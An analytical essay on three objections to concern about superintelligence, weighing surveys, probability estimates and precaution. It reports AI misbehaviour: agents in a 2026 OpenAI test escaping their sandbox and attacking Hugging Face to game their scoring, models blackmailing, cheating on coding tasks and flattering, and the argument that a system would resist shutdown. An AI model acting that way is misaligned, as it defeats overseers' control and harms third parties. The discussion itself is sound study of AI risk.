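# Three objections to concern about superintelligence (fear-mongering, disregard of technological progress, and romanticism) and the replies to them

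## The concern and the three objections

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning, research and persuasion. No one has built one. Alan Turing already wondered what position people would be in if machines came to think better than they do. Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, many computer scientists and philosophers have warned that such a system could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. A danger on that scale is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The concern about superintelligence is the view that building it carries an existential risk large enough to act on now.

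Some critics of this view make technical arguments. Others criticize the people who issue the warnings, saying that they spread fear, ignore centuries in which feared technologies turned out well, or oppose change out of nostalgia. These objections need different handling from technical arguments because they can be true of the people giving the warnings without making the danger any smaller.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that critics and defenders alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They used "existential" to mean extinction alone, since most of the debate is about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's wider definition also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out. The difference matters for superintelligence because a system could take every important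 decision away from people and still leave them alive.

### The argument for the concern

Defenders set the argument out in varying numbers of steps. Four premises carry it:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may differ from human goals.
3. A superintelligence with different goals would have both the means and reasons to override human beings.
4. Humanity may get no second try.

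The argument that people can build such a system starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object. In October 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, what evidence could show that no other arrangement of atoms outperforms it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that can improve its own design becomes better at improving designs, a loop that might carry it far past human ability in a short time. The argument does not depend on this loop, though a fast rise would leave less time to correct mistakes. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not protected them from a species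 that outdoes them in most other respects.

One reason a superintelligence might want something different from what its makers want is that people are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and could no longer eat. Another reason is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell grants that the program may understand the trouble perfectly well, but if its makers left the relevant human values out of its goal, that understanding gives it no reason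 to stop.

The premise about means and reasons rests on the idea of instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve some further goal. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, holds more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. It therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or reprogram it, even if it has no instinct of self-preservation. The means it could use, according to Swoboda and colleagues, include manipulation, trading on financial markets, breaking into military and industrial networks, and copying itself to many places.

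Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have good reason to preserve humanity, since it would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy ran without them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it would find ways to get resources without willing human help. Their reply depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at everything, since such a system would foresee whatever they tried. It is much less clear how far a system would get if it were only somewhat better than people, or better at most things but poor at a few.

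Engineers have made most technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. The last premise is that this method may not be available here, because a system that had taken control would not let people redesign it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects AI systems to fail in lesser ways first and developers to learn from those failures. How much they could learn depends largely on whether the small failures would resemble the large one. If a system behaved well for as long as people could still stop it, its early record would look reassuring, but developers would learn very little from it.

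Together, the premises support a claim about risk rather than a prediction, which is why two of them contain the word "may". Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of contingencies, any of which could fail. He is right that this lowers the probability. If each of the four premises had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 6 per cent. Whether 6 per cent is small depends on what is at stake, and experts' own estimates vary widely. The word "now" needs a separate defence. Russell defends it with the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know beforehand how long the work would take.

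### The objections at their strongest

Fear-mongering is deliberately stirring up fear beyond what the evidence supports, for some purpose. Critics who see it in warnings about superintelligence argue that nobody has observed one, so claims about the size of the danger rest on scenarios, and that the people who describe those scenarios tend to benefit from them. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. Researchers and campaigners who warn of catastrophe depend on grants and attention. The critics add that the fear itself does harm. According to Swoboda and colleagues, *Nature*'s editorial board argued in 2023 that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, helps technology firms attract investment and escape regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. The board wanted less fear-mongering and more action on the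 harms AI already causes.

The objection from technological progress appeals to history. People have dreaded new machines for centuries, but the machines arrived anyway, and life became longer and richer. Since such fears have usually been wrong, the objection goes, a new warning of the same type is probably wrong too, and heeding it would mean giving up real benefits. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said, "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." He attributed the fear to ignorance of what the technology will do to people's livelihoods and sense of self, and complained that gloomy forecasts leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

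Romanticism was a movement in thought and art, beginning in the late eighteenth century, that set nature, feeling and tradition against mechanism and industry. Critics who call the concern about superintelligence romantic believe it has the same root. They think people are attached to a world in which they are the cleverest beings, and mistake the passing of that world for a catastrophe. On this view, the argument's second premise is harmless by itself, because a mind with different goals from ours is a disaster only to someone who has already decided that present human goals ought to prevail. The AI researcher Eray Özkural made a cruder and weaker version of the objection in 2017, when he called several organisations that study AI risk "neo-Luddites" who wanted to found a new religion and preserve the existing order. He also accused them of being part of a plot by the American financial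 elite.

### Direct objections and dismissals

A direct objection denies a premise of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, disputes the claim that a superintelligence would have reasons to override people. He writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks fears of an AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when a machine could be brilliant and have no wish to dominate anyone. His opponents also separate intelligence from goals, a view known as the orthogonality thesis, but they disagree with him about what follows from it. Russell replies that nobody needs to build in a wish to dominate, because seeking control is a useful step towards almost any goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, counters that engineers good enough to build such an effective machine would have to be extremely careless to leave out the obvious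 safeguards. Both sides here are arguing about how capable machines will behave, and better knowledge of such machines could settle the matter.

A dismissal gives a reason not to examine the argument at all, such as its source, its tone or the fate of similar claims. The standard example is the label "Luddite", originally the name for English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "artificial intelligence alarmists". Even if the label fitted every one of them, all four premises could still be true. Russell calls this kind of charge *ad hominem* and compares it to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they ask for control of the fission reaction. He also lists distinguished people who have raised concerns, among them Turing, Good, Marvin Minsky,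 Norbert Wiener and Bill Gates. The list is evidence against the charge of ignorance, but whether the concern is true does not depend on who holds it.

Dismissing an argument is sometimes justified. A physicist can rightly throw away plans for a perpetual-motion machine unread, because she knows that no such machine can work. Whether a dismissal is justified depends largely on which of three things it is meant to show.

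An objection might show that the conclusion is false, or at least improbable. To do this, the critic needs a fact that tends to accompany false conclusions. A long record of failed warnings could be such a fact, if the warning about superintelligence really is of the same kind. The record would make the conclusion less likely, but the critic still wouldn't know which premise is false.

A more modest conclusion is that the speaker's warning is not evidence of danger. Suppose an executive would warn of disaster just as readily if there were no danger. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the warning equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the warning's probability if the danger is real to its probability if it is not. Here the two probabilities are equal, so a listener who had put the danger at 5 per cent should leave it at 5 per cent. The estimate would fall only if warnings were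 more likely when there was nothing to fear. Discrediting a warner therefore removes a reason to believe the warning without giving a reason to think it false. Losing that reason can still be serious for a listener who cannot judge the technical premises and has been relying on the expert's word.

A critic might instead argue that acting on the conclusion would be unwise even if it is true. Pinker, who also argues against the premises, holds that sowing fear about hypothetical disasters can itself endanger humanity. Such a critic has to compare what the warnings lead people to do, and what harm that does, with what would happen if everyone kept quiet. Proving that the warners are sincere, or even that they are right, would not answer this objection.

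### How the surveys sort the objections

It is unclear where dismissals fit in the existing surveys of AI risk scepticism. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted some 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, and nearly all of its thirteen entries are direct objections, such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that people can always turn it off. He includes "Luddite", "alarmism" and "fearmongers" in a long list of insults in his introduction but does not classify them. His list of arguments left for future work includes two relevant ones: that the researchers are crazy or uneducated and therefore wrong, and that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying anybody.

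Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and openly declares his bias, also attributes the sceptics' views to their salaries and compares the industry's conflict of interest with that of tobacco and oil companies. This too is a dismissal, aimed at the sceptics instead of the people who are concerned. The conflict of interest may be a good reason to discount what AI developers say about safety, but it does not answer Pinker's argument.

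Two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, arranged the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", a scheme that assumes the objections are mistaken. It gives dismissals more space, with one section on gatekeeping and *ad hominem* argument, which includes Özkural's charge, and another on using history to predict the future. Its main reply to the historical argument is that AI is progressing at an unprecedented and sometimes exponential pace. A sceptic can accept that pace and still ask why it should lead to disaster.

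*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, comes closer to separating premises from dismissals. Most of its headings deny a premise: superintelligence is not coming, it could not take over, it would not want to, or people will solve the problem in time. Another group of arguments welcomes the replacement of humanity. The post groups past false alarms, the "weirdness" of the idea and the ulterior motives of its promoters under "outside view", which means judging a claim by its general type rather than its details. It lists these as reasons to think that superintelligence is not coming, which is odd, because the promoters' motives have no bearing on whether engineers will succeed in building it.

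The post also cites a British poll of people who put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe below 1 per cent. Of these, 61 per cent expected civilisation to end first, 35 per cent did not believe that AI would want to defeat humanity, and 34 per cent did not believe that it could. These are all direct objections, and the post gives no figure for people who simply distrust the people giving the warnings.

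Swoboda and colleagues instead rebuilt three popular arguments with explicit premises. Two concern whether it is wise to act on the warnings. The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms. The argument from human frailty is that AI endangers people only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so it is enough to work on those. The checkpoints argument, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system before it can harm them, is a direct objection to the concern. Swoboda and colleagues find none of the three compelling. They take most seriously the chance to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but doubt that people would recognise the moment or agree to act on it. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development,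 so this examination too comes partly from the side that issues the warnings.

They undertook it because they had found hardly any scholarly publications that developed the sceptical position rigorously. Critics had instead written opinion pieces and given interviews. The main exception they name is a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who question whether defenders of the concern can combine the orthogonality thesis with the rest of their case. This assessment dates from January 2025 and was a little overstated even then. Yampolskiy's bibliography contains several sceptical articles in academic and professional journals, including ones by Selmer Bringsjord, by Alan Bundy, and by Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, though Bundy's article and Dubhashi and Lappin's are three pages each.

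The imbalance could arise whichever side is right, so it shouldn't count as evidence for the concern. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy relay a plausible explanation of how this could happen. People who find the opening arguments unconvincing stop reading, so the deeper arguments reach mainly those who already agree. Believers then see an answer to every sceptic, and very few sceptics read far enough to write a rejoinder.

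## When a warning is alarmist

### Four kinds of warning

Suppose a doctor finds a lump and tells the patient that there is a 10 per cent chance of cancer. The news is frightening. If the lump turns out to be benign, the doctor has raised a false alarm, which is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. She has still done her job well, provided that about one in ten lumps of that kind is malignant. If she had told the patient that he was almost certainly dying, she would have been alarmist, even if the lump had turned out to be malignant.

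Alarmism is alarm out of proportion to the evidence, whether or not it is sincere. Fear-mongering is always deliberate and serves a purpose, as when a surgeon exaggerates a risk to sell an operation. To tell the four kinds of warning apart, a listener has to ask whether the claim fits the evidence available at the time, whether the speaker believes it, and what the speaker wants to achieve with it.

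| | Fits the evidence? | Sincere? | Purpose | Was the harm coming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | Yes | Usually | Any | Yes |
| Honest false alarm | Yes | Yes | To inform or protect | No |
| Alarmism | No | Perhaps | Any | Perhaps |
| Fear-mongering | No, and the speaker knows it | Not about the size of the danger | To gain something from the fear | Perhaps |

The tests don't include how frightening the claim sounds. Even a wish to frighten people doesn't prove that a warning is alarmist, since someone who shouts "fire" in a burning theatre has that wish too. Nobody can yet fill in the last column for superintelligence, so a listener has to start with the evidence.

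### The argument behind the charge

As an argument, the charge of alarmism runs as follows:

1. The evidence supports only a small risk from superintelligence, or none.
2. The warnings claim a large risk.
3. The warnings are therefore alarmist.

The conclusion follows from the definition of alarmism. To call the warnings fear-mongering, a critic must also show that the people giving them know they are going beyond the evidence, which is a question about their motives.

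Many of the warnings do claim a large risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The objection that such warnings are alarmist therefore depends mostly on its claim about the evidence, which critics need to defend. They can't do so just by saying that no superintelligence has ever harmed anyone, because none exists, and that would be true whether the risk was large or small.

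### What AI researchers estimate

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has led four surveys of published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents, selected at random, got a version about the next 100 years or one about human inability to control advanced AI systems.

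*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 estimates for the general question. The results of the next round appeared in September 2026. The figures below come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 2,052, or 1,580 after screening |
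| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in respondents' answers. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 once half of them answer 10 or more. In 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent already did so, depending on the question. In 2024, 51 per cent did across the three versions. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gives very high answers. In 2024, 26 per cent of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

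In 2023, 68.3 per cent of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Portfolio also cites a different study, in which only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can put a risk at 5 per cent and worry more about something more likely.

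Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed to funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

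Self-selection can also greatly affect a survey's result. When researchers put almost the same question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end. She also found that the median among respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group.

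That last result is good evidence that worried people did not flood the survey. It doesn't answer Dietterich, because people who have hardly thought about a subject may be the most easily swayed by a question's wording. The response rate also fell between the two rounds while the estimates rose, so part of the rise may reflect who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

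Even if every researcher who ignored the 2024 invitation thinks the risk is zero, about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues still put it at 10 per cent or more. They would make up under 4 per cent of the invitation list, but that is too many people to dismiss as cranks.

The respondents may be wrong. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting, and the survey answers support this. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 56 years apart. The survey therefore can't establish that the risk is 5 or 10 per cent, but it does refute one defence of the charge of alarmism, that people who understand the technology see nothing to worry about.

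Researchers' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers could be better informed, because they see unreleased systems. Their views could also reflect their choice to work among people who expect explosive growth, and 25 interviews are too few to tell which explanation is right.

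### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Survey answers from December 2024 predate an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to get around it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, adds that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, and that other developers soon disclosed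 similar incidents.

This supports one part of the argument for concern, the claim that a system will pursue whatever helps with its task. The agents had a test to pass, and a break-in seemed likely to help them pass it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport instead blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and releasing the agents into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one lasts long enough to win a navigation contest. In his view, the danger is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

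Newport may well be right about the negligence. If he is, the incident counts against Yann LeCun's assurance that engineers able to build a dangerous machine would have to be extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards. On Newport's account, the engineers in this case were that careless with a system far short of superintelligence.

The incident is much weaker evidence of an existential risk. A swarm of agents trying to beat a test is very different from a system that seeks lasting control and can keep it against people who know what it is doing. Hubinger himself said the risk from current models is low. Killing people would also take more than hacking. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, explains that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature,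 order and environment, and that a single error ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks a smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. That person could do the physical work, but the biology would be just as difficult.

Both sides can also cite the incident as a small failure that comes before any large one. As the sceptics expect, people discovered the failure, investigated it and published what they learned. The other side worries because people discovered it only after it happened.

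### The case that the evidence is thin

Before these incidents, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was almost no evidence for the most extreme form of the concern. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods give AI systems preferences very unlike human ones, and that a sufficiently powerful system with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect.

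Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, since they admit it would be unreasonable to demand a superintelligence to examine. Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and that these are human vices, which fit a theory of human-like motives better than a theory of alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to be friendly, but one could just as easily suspect that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

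By the rules of probability, if bad behaviour makes it more likely that an AI model has a dangerous motive, the absence of bad behaviour must make it less likely, at least slightly. Anyone who treats a model's blackmail as evidence of such a motive must therefore count millions of harmless conversations as some evidence against one. Good behaviour can still be weak evidence, just as an interviewer learns little from a candidate's good manners because nearly everyone is polite at interviews.

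How much they count depends on whether a dangerous system would behave differently at this stage. One reader of the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, may not appear until a system is capable of it, and that critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations as contrived. Calling blackmail a human vice does not make it reassuring either, since, as another reader pointed out, a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous without having alien preferences.

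Barnett and colleagues also object to the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares make between training and natural selection, whose results, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains none of what a brain learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect developers to get what they train for. That may not be very reassuring, because if OpenAI's agents had learned in training to chase high scores, the behavior that led them to Hugging Face was what their training rewarded.

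Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious ones. The claim that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance cannot easily be falsified, because no single outcome would refute it, and the same is true of the claim that the risk is negligible. Some of the more specific claims behind these estimates can be tested. One is that capable agents will exceed their authority to finish a task if given the opportunity. The tests of 2026 could have produced evidence against this claim but did not. No comparable test yet addresses the claim that a superintelligence would almost surely want something fatal to humanity.

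Some critics say that the whole scenario comes from science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted this reaction in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes it in a list of objections. Newport calls the idea of AI that improves itself a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The source of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, but the charge has some force as a warning about how people judge stories. A detailed scenario often feels more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. They say that events need not go that way, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* acknowledges, but readers may remember the story better than this caveat.

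Newport's main claim, which does not depend on the label, is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. If he is right, the risk in the next few years is small. One of his readers answered that models had made very rapid progress in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark. Another replied that benchmarks are contained tests of knowledge and reveal little about raw intelligence.

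### Whether the probabilities are invented

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the danger from below 0.01 per cent (LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20 per cent. Some of these people count only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment, but that cannot explain a gap of this size. Nobody calculated the figures from past cases, so critics say they are made up.

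An experiment supports this suspicion. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the usual ones. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once. She adds that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1 into a survey, not 5. She also says that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have not.

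Grace's replies make it unlikely that most respondents meant a tiny number and typed a large one, but they don't show whether a sincere answer of 5 per cent has anything to do with the true risk. Her practical answer is that every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess, and a stated guess is easier to criticise than a hidden one. A government that decides to do nothing, for example, has in effect assumed that the probability is too low to justify acting.

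If, as the complaint holds, no evidence fixes the number, then no evidence shows that the number is small, which the charge of alarmism assumes. The complaint does support modesty about estimates. It would be fair to call someone alarmist for insisting on 40 per cent as if it had been measured, and equally fair to call LeCun's figure overconfident.

### When precaution pays

A warning can be worth acting on even if it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a loss L, and suppose that a precaution costs C and removes a share r of that probability. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

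C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

Responding to every alarm can still be worthwhile when 99 out of 100 are false. If each response does 5 units of harm and the one real event would do 1,000 if nobody responded, responding every time does 500 units of harm and prevents 1,000. For a single alarm, p is 0.01, L is 1,000 and, if the response always works, r is 1, so p × r × L is 10, twice the harm of responding. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of disease, calls this the smoke-detector principle and uses it to explain why people have so much needless anxiety and pain. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn the toast because one missed fire would do far more harm than the false alarms.

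The result depends on the numbers. If the response worked only half the time, the two sides of the formula would be equal, and if only one alarm in 500 were real, responding would be a waste. The principle also does not excuse exaggeration. A detector that displayed "1 per cent chance of fire" would be just as worth heeding, without being alarmist.

For superintelligence, r is as uncertain as p. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the precaution may remove hardly any of the risk. C includes the benefits people would lose by delaying AI. The formula also compares acting with never acting, but many researchers would prefer to wait and learn more. The Argument describes Yudkowsky's answer to them: if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards. At 1 per cent you would still ground it. But stopping AI development means giving up much more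 than grounding a plane does, and the case for waiting is stronger if clear warning signs would come before the point of no return.

A standard objection is that this reasoning would justify anything, because however small p is, someone can name an L large enough to outweigh the cost. In the philosophical example known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to torment a vast number of people if you refuse. You can't be absolutely certain that he is lying, so the formula seems to require you to hand it over.

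Part of the reply is that a threat with no evidence behind it is no more probable than its opposite, that paying him will bring about the torment, so the two cancel out. The other part is that concern about superintelligence does not depend on vast numbers. Even counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, a precaution that removes one hundredth of a 5 per cent risk has an expected saving of about 4 million lives. If the risk is one in a billion, the same precaution has an expected saving of less than a tenth of a life, which would justify hardly any money or effort. So the formula does not justify every precaution, because the result depends on p.

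### "Could" and "will"

Warnings about superintelligence differ greatly in strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes several bad outcomes and adds that none of them is "a foregone conclusion". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Soares told Scripps News that the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome".

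Claims also become stronger as other people repeat them. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Grace admits that it isn't clear how much of the answer concerns extinction, but headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the estimate of more than 10 per cent is Hubinger's and covers the next decade. The summary at the top attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and says "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Someone who read only the summary could fairly find it alarmist, but wouldn't know Hubinger's view.

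Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that a superintelligence would destroy humanity if somebody built one with anything like present methods. According to The Argument's reviewer, they need at least four things to be true. A superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that would destroy humanity as a side effect, every existing plan to prevent this would fail, and nobody could build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. If each were 90 per cent likely given the others, the conclusion would be about 66 per cent likely. To reach 95 per cent, each would have to be nearly 99 per cent likely. The reviewer accepts the first, is unsure about the second and complains that the book barely argues for the last.

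Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they think most possible goals are fatal to humanity and survival would take unusual luck. Barnett and colleagues reply that developers do not pick goals at random but train for a particular kind of behaviour. That dispute is unsettled, and near-certainty of extinction would be justified only if Yudkowsky and Soares had already won it. The charge of alarmism is therefore a serious objection to their book's title, even though they may believe every word of it.

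An estimate of 5 or 10 per cent needs much less support. It allows for a good chance that Barnett and colleagues are right about training, that Newport is right about language models, and that people will catch the failures in time. It could still be alarmist. If the evidence supported LeCun's 0.01 per cent, an estimate of 5 per cent would be 500 times too high. But a critic would have to produce evidence for the lower figure, and doubting the evidence behind the warnings does not do that.

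## Who gains from the warnings, and whether they do harm

Critics complain that warnings about superintelligence serve the interests of the people who give them, and that the alarm itself does harm. Neither complaint settles how large the danger is. Critics made both many times in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) gives Coxon's own estimate of that risk as about 10 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, then posted that he put the risk at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

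Others had resigned with similar warnings. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. Coxon's announcement had a much larger effect. National news programmes interviewed him, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon and called for the industry to slow down.

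Writing in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that reporters had asked so little about where these claims came from. Most had assumed that the people who make a technology must know it best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow". Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has come to believe it. He objects that people who argue about percentages have already accepted the industry's picture of what it is building, though he doesn't accuse Coxon of lying.

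Writing for GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge amounts of money, much of it borrowed, on data centres. Investors pay more for a product that sounds all-powerful, and a slowdown would suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. Bremmer concluded that AI leaders exaggerate, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically", although some of the risks are real. He also found the warnings vague. Coxon, pressed by an interviewer on how AI would end humanity, mentioned a synthetic virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer calls such events crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

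### Advertising, regulatory capture and religion

The simplest complaint about who gains is that the warnings are advertising. The technology critic Paris Marx makes this complaint in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World So It Can Fill Its Pockets*.

The September warnings were a strange choice as advertising, though. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow fast to justify their valuations. The bill Sanders was drafting would even make the companies' main project a crime.

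At the end of September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported on a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus. According to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence for either side, because companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose material risks, and shareholders can sue over an omission. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of, and Anthropic's might well have included this one even if nobody at the company believed it.

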